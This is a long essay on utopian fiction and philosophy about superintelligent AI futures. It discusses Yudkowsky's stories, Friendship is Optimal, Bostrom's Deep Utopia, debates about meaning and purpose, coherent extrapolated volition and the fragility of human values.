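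Critics have a serious complaint about how the story treats women. When LessWrong members reread it in 2013, one reader said it seemed to assume that everyone is heterosexual and belongs to one of exactly two genders, and that each gender wants the other only for romance. The reader wrote that even a five-year-old would ask about "my friends who are girls". Stephen mentions no female colleagues or teammates. Helen and Lisa never appear, and the only female character with any lines is a beautiful, weeping woman whom the AI made for him.

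Defenders replied that the story is called a *failed* utopia, so the AI's narrow idea of women is part of the failure. The story covers about ten minutes in the life of a man in shock, who has little time to list his friends. Yudkowsky also said he didn't imagine the verthandi as doormats, and asked for some sympathy for someone born five minutes earlier into such a mess. He wondered whether women would be as ready to defend a version about Helen and the partner made for her.

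This defence works against the charge that Yudkowsky approves of the arrangement. It works less well against the charge that he overlooked friendship and family. In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, which he wrote in his own voice, men and women also have nothing more to do with each other once they no longer need each other for love. The omission weakens the story even on its own terms, because taking a daughter from her father is at least as cruel as ending a marriage, and an ideal partner does not make up for it.

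CelestAI would not have done this to Stephen. If his whole family had uploaded and wanted to stay together, they could have shared a shard. Yet according to a commenter on *Failed Utopia #4-2*, Yudkowsky also found the world of *Friendship is Optimal* distasteful, which puzzled several readers.

### Stories, pain and the Superhappies

Stephen's story is gripping partly because he is miserable. In *Serious Stories* (2009), Yudkowsky considers the standard advice that fiction needs conflict and authors should make their characters suffer. He complains that every utopia so far has been "a place where you wouldn't actually want to live", a line that *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story* quotes. He had earlier thought that nobody could write enjoyable stories about a good future, but this view had begun to worry him because it suggested that such a future might contain no stories worth telling.

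A life can be excellent without making a good story, though, and we wouldn't want to live through most of the novels we love. Caroline may be miserable partly because a novel needs conflict. Iceman could let many of his residents be happy because much of his story's conflict happens outside the shards.

Yudkowsky doesn't think pleasure needs pain for contrast, since the brain handles them differently. He thinks the two are badly out of balance, because it is much easier to cause someone terrible pain than equally intense pleasure. One option is to abolish pain altogether. He leans towards removing the grinding and pointless kinds and adding more pleasure, but he isn't sure this could last.

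His novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) tests that preference. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and die in agony, and consider this the heart of morality. The humans are appalled and discuss stopping them by force. Then they meet the far more powerful Superhappies, who feel no pain and are just as appalled that humans let their children suffer. The Superhappies propose to remove pain from humanity, along with embarrassment and the miseries of romance. Each species would also take on some of the others' values, so humans would eat their own infants, but only before the infants became conscious.

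The humans can't easily explain why they may reform the Babyeaters but the Superhappies may not reform humanity. Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal" ending, the Superhappies reform humanity. In the "True" ending, the crew cut off the Superhappies' route to the rest of humanity by destroying an inhabited star system, which kills billions of people. The labels suggest that he thought the humans should choose the True ending, but many readers preferred the Normal one. They thought losing pain was a small loss, or none, compared with so many deaths. Others felt that the altered people would no longer have been human in the way that mattered.

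We can't tell from these reactions how much people value pain, because the Superhappies' plan also includes eating infants, and they intend to carry it out even if people refuse. A reader who would gladly take a pill against pain might still fight a species that forced it on everybody. According to lincolnquirk and Multicore, Fun Theory works with the values people already have, but people may drop those they would rather be without, such as bloodlust. Pain might be one of these, but then the people who feel it should decide.

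The shards' treatment of pain is very close to what Yudkowsky says he prefers. Things can go wrong for a resident, but not so badly that she never recovers. Prime Intellect ends all the pain that people don't ask for, and lets the Death Jockeys have as much as they like. Someone can still go badly wrong in Cyberspace, as AnneMarie did. It seems perverse to count her case in Cyberspace's favour, so whatever risk a good life needs, it can't be the risk of just any disaster.

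### If a good future would frighten us

In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky guesses that Benjamin Franklin, if brought to the present, would agree that life had improved but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. We find the past just as strange. In the sixteenth century people burned cats for entertainment, and in some films from around 1950 a man slaps a woman and no one makes much of it. If our descendants improve on us as much as we have improved on our ancestors, their world should shock us too, partly because it is better.

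Yudkowsky tried to invent a future like this. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he put it in. For example, he loves the idea of science as public knowledge, so he abolished textbooks and made it as rude to discuss science in public as it is to give away the end of a film. To his surprise, the result appealed to him more than any of his serious proposals, which he had designed to look safe and sensible. He began to wonder whether comfortable utopias appeal mainly to people who live in constant danger, and would suit their own inhabitants less well.

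He knows this doesn't make shock a recommendation. Most possible changes are for the worse, and he calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all bad arguments. A commenter adds that since Franklin's day parts of the world have gone right and parts have gone horribly wrong. Thomas Carlyle, the Victorian critic of democracy, might also be disgusted by the present, but he would say he had predicted it.

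Horror is then only weak evidence that a future is bad. Suppose 95% of bad futures and 90% of good ones would horrify us. If we initially think a future is equally likely to be good or bad, our horror should raise the probability that it is bad from 50% to only about 51%. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever good and bad futures are almost equally likely to horrify us.

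One exchange on LessWrong shows how hard it can be to tell a utopia from a horror. A commenter described a botched future in which people have endless fun while knowing that everything about it is wrong. Another asked whether we could be sure that utopia doesn't feel like that at first. The first commenter explained that they had meant something like compulsory heroin.

The compulsory heroin is easier to judge than the feeling of wrongness because we can say what it does to people. A reader who is horrified by CelestAI because it kills intelligent aliens has a reason that would still hold if the horror wore off, while someone who shudders at the ponies may only be reacting to something strange. In a harder example, the future humans of *Three Worlds Collide* have legalized rape, and the younger characters find the old law quaint. Yudkowsky apparently meant this to show how far values can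 move. Many readers were disgusted, but they could also say who would be hurt, which Franklin couldn't do if he were only startled by our clothes.

Horror can also come from our allegiances. Four years after Davis's frightened comment on *Failed Utopia #4-2*, someone, apparently an older Davis, replied to it. The commenter accused the younger Davis of trying to look as horrified as possible for political reasons, because a world that separates men and women insults people who want the sexes to become more alike. The commenter thought the story's world would still be a huge gain over ours, large enough in principle to compensate everyone who lost by it.

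Franklin could check whether to trust his disgust by spending a few years here and talking to people who disagree about almost everything, some of whom would tell him he was right. A visitor to a shard could also talk to the residents, but CelestAI has chosen who lives there and has changed some of their minds. If she came to love the shard after a few years, she would have to ask whether she had got used to a better world or CelestAI had found the right things to say to her.

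## Bostrom's solved world and later attempts to describe a good version

The visitor's doubts about the shard come from being unable to trust CelestAI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would still have to worry about if they could trust the AI completely. He is best known for *Superintelligence* (2014), about how AI might destroy humanity, but *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that we develop superintelligence safely and use it well. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The path to utopia* (2024), he says he sets aside how to make AI do what we want, how to stop people misusing it and how to treat digital minds.

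Bostrom calls the result a *solved world*. Even there, some wishes go unfulfilled. If two billionaires each want the world's biggest yacht, no amount of wealth will satisfy both. He is more interested in what happens to the wishes that the AI can grant.

### When effort is no use

In most older utopias, everyone has enough and machines may do all the paid work, but people still have reasons to do things for themselves, such as exercising to stay fit or studying to learn French. Hammerton's (2024) academic review of Bostrom's book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom calls the loss of paid work *shallow redundancy*. Bostrom's answer is a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, nature, sport and conversation.

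*Deep redundancy* means that human effort no longer serves any practical purpose, even in private life. Bostrom calls this a *post-instrumental* condition. Tiny machines could get your body into shape while you slept, and an AI could edit French into your brain. According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, AI would be superhuman at child care too. A father reading to his daughter at bedtime would know a machine could do it better. Parenthood also wouldn't fill much of a very long life, since raising one child takes about twenty years, which is 0.2% of a 10,000-year life.

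Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. People have always had to do things like earn a living and brush their teeth, and he wonders what would give us shape if we no longer had to.

He also describes a *plastic* world, in which people can change their own minds and bodies as they like. The shards come close to this, although CelestAI decides which changes to offer. Cyberspace is much less plastic, and residents presumably still have to study to learn French.

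### Five rings of defence

Bostrom suggests five things that could keep life in a solved world from being empty. According to The Independent, he calls them "five rings of defence".

Bostrom begins with pleasure, which he says might turn out to be the most important thing of all. He thinks people dismiss it too quickly because they imagine a drug addict on a filthy mattress, and he expects that many critics would change their minds if they tried the pleasures that a mature technology could offer. They might, but trying heroin can also change someone's mind about it, so this wouldn't tell us much about whether the critics had been wrong.

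Bostrom calls the next ring *experience texture*, meaning that the pleasure comes with something worth attending to, such as beauty or an important truth. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines residents with the taste of a great literary critic, or with minds that can appreciate art as far beyond us as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog.

The resident described so far is passive. Bostrom therefore adds *autotelic* activities, which people do for their own sake. In a blog post about the book, Daniel Smith mentions building sandcastles, bird-watching and witty conversation as examples.

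Some activities need a goal, and people can invent one. Bostrom calls this *artificial purpose* and uses golf as his example. Nobody needs the ball to go into eighteen holes, and a golfer could carry it there by hand, but her goal is to get it there with a club. A resident of a solved world can likewise choose a goal that requires her to act without the AI's help.

Bostrom's last ring consists of purposes that come from other people and from culture. If you want your friend to be happy, and she wants you to make her something yourself, nobody else can do it for you. Similarly, a family hasn't kept up its traditions if it sends robots to perform its rituals. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast, gives the example of a wedding speech. The couple would be disappointed to learn that an AI wrote it, however good it was.

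Bostrom thinks there may be many more reasons of this kind, which he calls *quiet values*. They include honouring one's ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are there all day but visible only after the sun goes down. At present, disease and injustice are so urgent that it would be odd to worry much about the shape of one's life.

It is hard to say how strong these quiet values are. People who already have money and leisure take up family history and elaborate dinner parties, which fits Bostrom's suggestion. But they also have jobs, illnesses and children to worry about, and nobody has yet lived for centuries with only quiet values to motivate them.

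### Boredom, interest, purpose and meaning

"Wouldn't it be boring?" can express several different complaints, and Bostrom separates them.

In a plastic world people could get rid of boredom, which is a feeling, but that wouldn't get rid of *boringness*, because a life can be boring without boring the person who lives it. Bostrom uses Peer, Greg Egan's contented maker of table legs, as his example too. But he doesn't think everything in a good life has to be new. In a passage Alexander quotes, he says the 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier. Peer had made 162,329 table legs, so Bostrom is surely teasing Yudkowsky, who found Peer's life horrifying.

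Bostrom also compares an adult's interests with a baby's. He admits that his lectures will probably never interest his students as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. As a percentage of what each already knows, a baby learns far more in a week than an adult does. But the adult understands more in absolute terms, and people who miss their childhoods may miss being looked after more than they miss learning fast. If so, a life doesn't have to keep growing by a fixed percentage to stay interesting. Bostrom imagines a mind that has stopped growing as a kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing although its rules stay the same.

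In the interview, Bostrom explains *purpose* as something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on your abilities. A life could be fascinating and still lack purpose, because shortcuts would make the effort pointless.

*Meaning* is harder to preserve. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. People whose efforts are all redundant would fail this test. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, probably better than we can, and asks why that shouldn't be enough. In his own theory, a life has meaning if it has a purpose that takes up much of the person's time and energy and reaches beyond her everyday concerns, and loving the good could be such a purpose.

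As Hammerton points out, this gives one plausible theory on which residents' lives have meaning, but Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against the others. Bostrom also suggests that wonderful experiences might make up for any shortage of meaning. Hammerton answers that we can't tell whether they would without some account of how much each is worth. A hedonist has such an account and will say that nothing is missing, but anyone who thinks meaning matters separately still needs one.

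### What reviewers object to

Alexander reads the book as a series of answers to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Wireheading could supply even the feeling of meaning, but some people would object that the feeling was false. Mountaineering satisfies some of them, because everyone already agrees that taking a helicopter to the top doesn't count. Others insist on making a difference to somebody, and Alexander finds Bostrom's answers to them a little gimmicky. For example, one person could arrange to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb helps someone.

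He also doubts that sport would survive. If a genetic test could show exactly how much each person could ever lift, and scientists had found the perfect training programme, a few people with the right genes would compete to follow it most exactly. One would lose because he missed a session for his mother's funeral. Once people can redesign their bodies, it is hard even to define an unfair advantage.

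The Economist observes that people happily play video games that computers would win. This is reassuring about machines being better than us, but Alexander's worry is that we will know too much about how the human players will do. Machines can also change how people play. Burke (2026), in *What if Everything Goes Right?*, notes that top chess players now must study computers' moves so closely that professional chess has become, in many ways, the art of imitating a machine. A solved world might therefore lose its champions even if amateurs keep playing.

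Bostrom's examples from religion have a similar weakness. A robot can't fast on someone's behalf, but a superintelligence might find out which religion, if any, is true. Alexander asks how people could pray if they had no unmet needs. They could still honour a grandmother's last wishes, but those wishes would rarely give them enough to do for a million years.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a more general complaint in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*. He argues that Bostrom asks how people very like himself, left-wing academics in rich Western countries, would want to live, and writes little about honour, conquest or having descendants as numerous as the stars. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) adds that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. If those cultures are right, people could solve the problem of lacking purpose by no longer minding the lack, and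 the reviewer can't see why Bostrom treats this as a minor detail.

Bostrom partly accepts the point about values. In the interview he says that people in a solved world might have to give up or rethink some of their values. In an article that Hanson quotes, he responds to those who want firmer conclusions by saying that the book is an exploration. He compares it to a particle accelerator, because it smashes values together to find out what they consist of. He also hopes it will put people in the right frame of mind if they ever have to decide what the future should be like. That is a reasonable aim, but someone making that decision would still want to know how to choose between pleasure and purpose when they conflict.

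Some readers think these problems aren't unique to utopia. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten agrees that most people's lives today have the same shortage of purpose, and concludes that this is a problem today too. Alexander notes that most of us aren't changing society, and that we could go on just getting by in a solved world, only much more happily.

### A promise with a penalty

Ines, an imaginary resident of a solved world, loves the piano. She promises that in ten years she will play all forty-eight preludes and fugues of Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* from memory. The AI could put them into her brain tonight, so she adds a rule that she must learn them by practising. If she fails, the AI will destroy a garden she has tended for sixty years, and it will not be allowed to restore or copy it.

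The rule works like the rules of golf. Nobody can do the practising for her, and she might fail. The garden also gives her an answer to Caroline's complaint that nothing depends on what people do, although the garden is at risk only because Ines put it there.

But the penalty doesn't make the recital more worth giving. If she had staked the garden on counting its blades of grass, the counting would have become urgent but still been pointless. A penalty can help someone stick to a goal she already has reason to pursue. Ines had a reason before she made the promise, which is that she loves the music.

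In the seventh year she is sick of Bach and asks the AI to release her from her promise. If it always agrees, the garden was never at risk, but if it never agrees, it may destroy something precious to enforce a promise she now thinks was stupid. She could have arranged beforehand for it to release her only if she asked every month for a year. That would stop her from abandoning the promise over one bad winter, but still let her out if she had a settled change of mind. Many countries make couples wait before they can divorce, for much the same reason.

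The problem is worse if the penalty is death. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where the AI's help stops, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. This is Alexander's favorite idea in the book, but he asks what should happen if the dying climber shouts that she regrets it. She could have a safe word, but then residents would have to decide whether to allow zones without one. He suggests that such politics could be a source of meaning.

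An ageless climber also risks more than we do. If a climb carries a 1% chance of death, someone with forty years left gives up about five months of expected life, while someone who could expect another 10,000 years gives up a century. An ageless person who makes one such climb every hundred years has only about an even chance of surviving for 6,900 years. Some people might think the climbing worth it, but it seems more sensible to take up something like gardening, where they would risk only the garden.

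The AI can probably tell on the first day whether Ines will succeed, but she can ask it not to say. This should satisfy Yudkowsky's requirement of a true victory, provided the AI only predicts the result and doesn't arrange it.

Suppose Ines's brother has wanted for years to hear her play these pieces. A perfect performance by the AI wouldn't give him what he wants, so she can do something for him that no one else can, and she doesn't need the penalty. If he had instead altered his brain so that he would be miserable unless she played, her reason would be more pressing, but he would have created it by threatening his own well-being. Bostrom's last ring is much more convincing when people already care about each other than when they set out to manufacture purposes.

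### A world where everyone is okay

Alexander's biggest complaint is that Bostrom includes several short stories but doesn't set any of them in utopia. Tamsin, a LessWrong member, has written a story set in a utopia, *everything is okay*. In it, a benevolent superintelligence called Elua looks after the world. Tamsin says the story shows the part of utopia where the author would like to live.

Some readers found it very moving. One writes that it leaves them longing for that world as if they had lost it long ago. Another had to read one line three times, where the narrator is confident that, whatever situation people are in, "somehow, they are okay". A third, who had felt that a utopia would make their achievements meaningless, felt this less strongly after reading it. These few comments suggest that a story doesn't need much hardship to make a good future attractive, at least to people who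 enjoy utopian fiction.

One commenter thought the world sounded unchallenging, and perhaps boring and pointless, but said most utopias sound that way to them. Tamsin replied that people who want challenges can probably find plenty. Tamsin would be happy with video games for a while, and might go back to designing them. Another commenter used to feel that self-chosen challenges were artificial, but came to dislike that feeling because it meant relying on somebody else for a reason to act. A third proposed a world that gives everyone the right challenge each day and eases off when they struggle, which is close to what CelestAI does for Light Sparks.

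Tamsin's reply is fair to people who enjoy games. It won't satisfy someone who wants the world to need them, because Elua's world is designed not to need anyone.

A more definite restriction concerns children. Asked about the rules for creating descendants, Tamsin refers to a related setting that allows copies of existing people but no children, because children are too hard to get right. Elua might find a way to allow them. Otherwise, people who want a family would have to accept a substitute, such as merging copies of two people's minds into one that agrees to become childlike. A commenter asks whether this utopia contains many people whom Elua prevents from starting families. Tamsin says yes, if no alternative would satisfy them.

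Having a child is one of the most common wishes, so this is a large exception in a world that is supposed to grant wishes. But the reason for it is serious, because a child can't agree beforehand to exist or to be the sort of person it will be. CelestAI creates minds freely and runs into this problem.

Elua also limits how much people may suffer. Tamsin would generally let residents alter their minds and then restore them from a backup if the change went badly. One commenter would rather give that power to three trusted friends than to a godlike machine. The restored person may be glad to have tried the change, as a friend of Tamsin's was after a terrible day on LSD, but Tamsin thinks the friend would have strongly disagreed that day. A rule like this would have saved AnneMarie and would rescue the climber in the crevasse, but it would let Ines lose her garden.

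### Better company than other people

Bostrom's last ring depends on people continuing to want things from one another. One writer on AI risk, who also thinks *Friendship is Optimal* makes readers long for its heaven, fears they will stop. The writer divides "doom" into seven layers and calls the outermost "existential ennui". In this layer, machines may become better than humans at satisfying every human desire, including the desire for company. Even if the AI is kind and generous, people would then have to live with their inferiority, perhaps alone, because nobody would choose their company over the machine's. The writer thinks people who worry about fake humans online are often hiding a worse fear, that the machines will beat them fairly.

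CelestAI's created friends solve this problem, since nobody has to spend all day around a being who is better at everything. But a resident may never matter to anyone CelestAI didn't make.

"Better" is ambiguous here. An AI could be wittier and more patient than your sister without being a better sister to you. People seem to love particular people, as Weijers's surveys suggested, so it is unlikely that everyone would abandon everyone else for a more charming AI.

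A milder version of the fear is more plausible, because friends can only spend an evening together if they are all free. Suppose two friends each spend 70% of their evenings with an AI. If they choose those evenings independently, both will be free on only 9% of evenings. Four such friends would all be free on less than 1%. Friends can make plans, but someone who never wanted an AI companion could still lose much of her friends' company.

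Greenberg tells Bostrom that a friend still prefers to discuss her problems with him, although some of her other friends would rather talk to an AI. Bostrom admits that a world of highly optimized companions provokes a "yuck", but wonders whether the reaction just reflects how older people grew up. Greenberg says that it matters to him whether his companions are conscious. Bostrom replies that people might stop thinking about the question, or that some of the companions might be conscious. Only the second reply answers Greenberg's worry, since the first just predicts that people would stop having it.

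### Purpose in 2026

By late 2026, mathematicians and computer scientists were beginning to learn what it is like for AI to solve their problems first. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes a week in which AI settled several famous problems. One, which his wife had worked on for roughly two years, was to find the fastest possible kind of method for connecting all the points of a network at the lowest total cost. The three researchers who published the answer wrote that AI had produced all the main ideas and they had checked and simplified them. Aaronson says that his drinking isn't sad, just "thirsty", and he hopes for a world that he and his children will be glad to live in.

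What a person loses when AI answers a question depends, in Yudkowsky's terms, on whether the point was the answer or the search. Anyone who mainly wanted to know the answer now has it, but someone who wanted to be the one to find it has lost that chance for good, even if they agree not to look at the answer.

Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, argues that people fear losing agency and purpose, and that medical breakthroughs won't remove this fear. That seems right, although it is no reason to refuse a cure. Becca Rothfeld heard similar worries while reporting on the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington for *The New Yorker*. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Can AI amplify the human life we want to protect?* (2026), people there objected to what AI might diminish even if it worked as intended. Rothfeld warns that if AI frees our time only for more AI, we get "a kind of Ponzi scheme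 that bottoms out in nothing". The Nonalgorithmic essayist replies from her own experience that talking to an AI can leave her with more to think about, as books did when she was a girl.

Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, is more cheerful. (A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn that averts disaster.) Chapman expects the things people find meaningful to change if AI satisfies every desire, but doubts that much meaning would disappear, because new meanings replace old ones all the time. Some people fear having nothing left to look forward to, but Chapman thinks hope was always a bad strategy because it distracts us from what is meaningful now. He suggests an improved version of village life might seem like heaven to many people.

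This usefully corrects the assumption that a life needs a grand project. But Chapman argues from experience of a world where people have always had to do things for themselves, and where new meanings grew up around those things as old ones faded. We don't know whether new meanings would grow as readily if nobody had to do anything.

*Deep Utopia* discusses at length how to pursue a goal without help, but says less about who should choose the goal. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) treats *end-setting*, the ability to state and revise one's own goals instead of accepting an optimized suggestion, as a capacity that people will still need when they delegate most tasks to AI. Ines chose Bach herself. If the AI had suggested the recital, knowing that she would love the idea, she would still have done all the practice herself. But she might reasonably mind that the idea came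 from the AI, especially if it had also suggested the last ten things she cared about.

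## What the disagreement shows about human values

Readers can give opposite verdicts on the shards without disagreeing about what is valuable. Some of the disagreement about granted-wish futures may still come from different values. Ines, for example, might mind that an AI chose her goals for her, while another resident of the same world might not care. But we need to know how much of the disagreement is about values before we conclude that people want very different things.

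### Three readers, four outcomes

Suppose three readers of *Friendship is Optimal* compare extinction, today's world continuing indefinitely, the shards, and an ideal future, ignoring what CelestAI does to aliens. They can score each future on a scale that the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) uses in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, some written with Fin Moorhouse. Extinction scores 0, and the best future we could realistically achieve scores 1. A future scores 0.2 if someone would be just as willing to have it for certain as to take a 20% chance of the best future and an 80% chance of extinction.

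| | Nadia | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Today's world | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The shards | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| An ideal future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Word for the shards | "Hell" | "Heaven" | "Hell" |

Nadia and Tom agree on every number. They use opposite words only because she compares the shards with the ideal and he compares them with today's world. Both would press a button that replaced today's world with the shards.

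Ruth uses the same word as Nadia but wouldn't press the button, because she doubts that people survive uploading. All three readers think the shards would be worth 0.2 if people survive and 0.01 if uploading kills them and leaves copies behind. Nadia and Tom are sure that people survive. Ruth thinks the chance is only 10%, so for her the shards are worth 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.03. She would press the button if she thought the chance was above about 21%.

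Whether an upload is the same person may not be an ordinary question of fact. Two people could agree about everything the tiny machines do to Síofra's brain and still disagree about whether she wakes up as Lavender. If Ruth learned all of that and still disagreed with Tom, their disagreement would be at least partly about what matters in survival, which is closer to a question of value. Whether Butterscotch is conscious is a clearer example of a factual dispute.

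Many real moral disputes stem from factual disagreements. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse from the same series, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society.

People can rank outcomes the same way without sharing values, though. Omar, a hedonist, puts the four outcomes in the same order as Nadia but gives the shards 0.9. Suppose they could either keep the shards or accept a coin toss between an ideal future and extinction. The toss is worth 0.5, so Nadia should take it and Omar should refuse. They agree about uploading and about what daily life in a shard is like, but they disagree about how much is missing from that life, and more information about CelestAI won't settle that.

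### Why people's values might converge

Nadia and Omar might still come to agree if they thought about it for long enough. One reason to expect this is that human minds are built alike, as Yudkowsky argues in his 2008 post *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. An emotion such as love depends on many genes working together, and evolution has to assemble them one at a time. If gene B is useful only to people who have gene A, natural selection will barely favour B until nearly everyone has A. If an emotion required ten genes, each carried independently by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so evolution could hardly have built the emotion that way. Anything as complicated as love or boredom should therefore be present in almost everyone.

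People differ genetically in many small ways, tens of thousands according to *On Universality and Uniqueness*, a paper on evolution and psychology. The paper argues that these differences are compatible with a universal human nature, since evolution produces both.

The small differences might matter a lot here. In *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, a reply to the unity claim, Kaj Sotala discusses a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. Cochran and Harpending accept that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations in the roughly 50,000 years since leaving their ancestral environment, but they dispute part of the claim that our minds have stayed the same. A small genetic change can't build a new emotion, but it could make an existing one stronger or weaker. Two people with the same mechanism for boredom could differ greatly in how quickly they tire of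 making table legs.

Upbringing also makes people's values differ. Nearly everyone is born able to learn a language, yet people speak thousands of different ones. So Yudkowsky's argument makes it likely that people's values have the same components, but doesn't show that people would weigh them the same way.

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. Prime Intellect grants the wishes people have now, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would work out what those wishes would become and act where they agreed. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, the design included a check on whether human values cohere, and the AI would shut itself down if they didn't. Yudkowsky therefore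 didn't have to be certain that they do, only hopeful enough to think the AI worth building.

An AI might need only partial agreement to do a lot of good. Nadia, Tom, Ruth and Omar would all want it to stop a plague and cure cancer. It could do those things and let people decide for themselves whether to live as ponies. But people would then have to bring about the ideal future themselves, and they might still disagree about what it was.

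Critics in the same discussion doubt that humanity has a single extrapolated volition. One complains that the proposal amounts to imagining how nice such a volition would be and then assuming it exists. Another points out that people may one day alter their moral instincts by genetic engineering, or very persuasive AIs may talk them out of their opinions, so the answer could depend on when the AI asks. CelestAI illustrates this worry, since it could make everyone's values agree by changing them.

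Yudkowsky thinks it is extreme to tell another human that the two of you have nothing to argue about. In a passage quoted in the discussion, he imagines a pill that would make psychopaths care about other people. If psychopaths who understood everything would choose to take it, he says, they still share a moral framework with the rest of us.

We can apply his test to Omar and Nadia by asking whether Omar, fully informed, would take a pill that made him care about contact with reality, and whether Nadia would take one that stopped her caring about it. If both would refuse, the test gives us no reason to expect them to agree. Even if one of them would take the pill, that person may not have shared the other's values all along. Hoppy Times eventually accepted a change of this kind, but only because CelestAI had left him miserable without it.

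### How fragile is value?

In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argues that leaving out a single component of human values could make an optimized future nearly worthless. If he is right, even a small disagreement about values could matter a great deal. A mind without boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. An AI that didn't value consciousness might fill the universe with machines that make real discoveries, with nobody there to enjoy them. He claims that more than one component is essential in this way, but not that all of them are.

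The best general argument the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds behind these examples, in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, is a version of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. Two sets of values may agree closely about the options people ordinarily face. But a very powerful AI can search through far stranger options and will pick whichever one scores highest by its own values, and that score may be no guide to how the option scores by the other set. Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight, because it doesn't explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace, who observes that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special ways of being slightly wrong.

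Grace's point matters because being wrong about emphasis can do much less damage than leaving something out. Suppose a ruler divides the future's resources between happiness and discovery, in shares *h* and *d*. The ruler values the result at *h*⁰·⁶ × *d*⁰·⁴, while you value it at *h*⁰·⁴ × *d*⁰·⁶. The ruler will spend 60% on happiness and 40% on discovery. You would have preferred the reverse, but by your formula the result is still worth 92% as much as the best possible split. If the ruler instead cares only about happiness, *d* is zero and the future is worth nothing to you.

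This is encouraging if people's values do have the same ingredients, but it isn't enough for the ruler to care about everything you care about. A ruler who adds the two goods together as 0.51*h* + 0.49*d* cares almost as much about discovery as about happiness. But this ruler will spend everything on happiness, because each unit of it is worth slightly more. Your formula requires some of both, so you would again get nothing.

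### Could people ruin the future for one another?

Carlsmith applies the fragility argument to people. If optimizing for slightly wrong values ruins the future, then two people whose values differ slightly might each ruin it for the other if they had unlimited power. Some of his friends would be content with a universe full of endlessly repeated bliss, or with people in experience machines, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of a ruined future. If these friends would still be content with such a future on reflection, Carlsmith says, then from Yudkowsky's point of view they are no better than an AI that would turn everything into paperclips. He admits that his friends are unusual, but the experience machine surveys suggest that many other people would also accept a future that Yudkowsky would reject.

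Optimists expect reflection to change the friends' minds. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical claim that nobody has defended. Yudkowsky himself argues that reality corrects false beliefs but not values. Someone who thinks he can fly will find out that he can't, while someone who values endless bliss can go on valuing it without being proved wrong. Yudkowsky made this point about AIs, but Carlsmith observes that it seems to apply equally to humans.

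Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree about which experience is the most pleasant. And many people mainly want good things for themselves and their families, so two people with identical tastes could still compete for the same galaxy.

Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander on why such disagreements rarely show up in daily life. Alexander compares moral systems to the train lines around San Francisco, which share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Under nearly every moral system, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong, because people devised the systems to fit the same familiar cases. At the extremes, he says, utilitarianism implies that we should fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality implies that we should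 spend all our time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stones.

Friends who have never disagreed about how to treat a neighbour may disagree about the shards, because granted-wish futures are far from the ordinary cases where their moral views agree. This probably explains much of the readers' split. But the extreme futures Alexander derives from each moral theory are caricatures, and hardly any utilitarians or believers want them. People often stop following their theory when they see where it leads.

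A LessWrong commenter makes a similar point in reply to Carlsmith. The commenter suggests that people's theories may mostly justify their instincts, and that someone who gained great power would revise the theory to fit the instincts. People disagree sharply in surveys about whether to endanger one life to save ten, but the commenter expects that they would act much more alike if their jobs regularly required such choices. That may be true of generals and surgeons, but it is less clear what we would instinctively do with a galaxy.

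Another commenter proposes averaging. The average of the four train lines' endpoints is roughly Mount Diablo, which looks like a sensible guess about where the tracks were heading, but nobody on the trains was trying to get there.

A better reply, which one commenter suggests, is that many people's values refer to other people's values. If part of what Omar wants is for Nadia to get what she wants, then he can rule the universe without ruining it for her. But he has to care about what Nadia wants, not only about what he thinks is good for her. The AI in *Failed Utopia #4-2* cares about Stephen's happiness but takes away his family. The commenter concedes that reflection might also weaken people's concern for one another's wishes, though it seems at least plausible that some people would keep it.

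People who don't care about each other can still sometimes agree on what an AI should do. One commenter imagines a world where everyone wants plenty of tasty food and nobody minds if the others starve. Any of them would be a terrible dictator, but they could all support building an AI that feeds everyone, because each can get what they want from an AI that includes their values without being in charge themselves.

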